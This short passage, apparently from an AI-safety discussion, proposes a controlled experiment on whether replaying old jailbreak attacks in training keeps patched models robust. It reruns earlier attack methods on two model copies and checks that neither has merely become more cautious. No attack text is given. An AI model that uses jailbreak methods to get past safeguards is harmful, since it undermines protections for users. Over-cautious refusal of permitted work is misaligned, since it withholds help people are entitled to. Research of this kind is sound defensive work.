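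It is still unclear how much replay helps against jailbreaks, because a good final score could also come from the other training. A direct test would apply the same series of patches to two copies of a model, but use replay, by including old attacks in the training data, for only one. After each patch, researchers would rerun every earlier attack method on both copies, adapting it to each, and check that neither copy had simply become more cautious.
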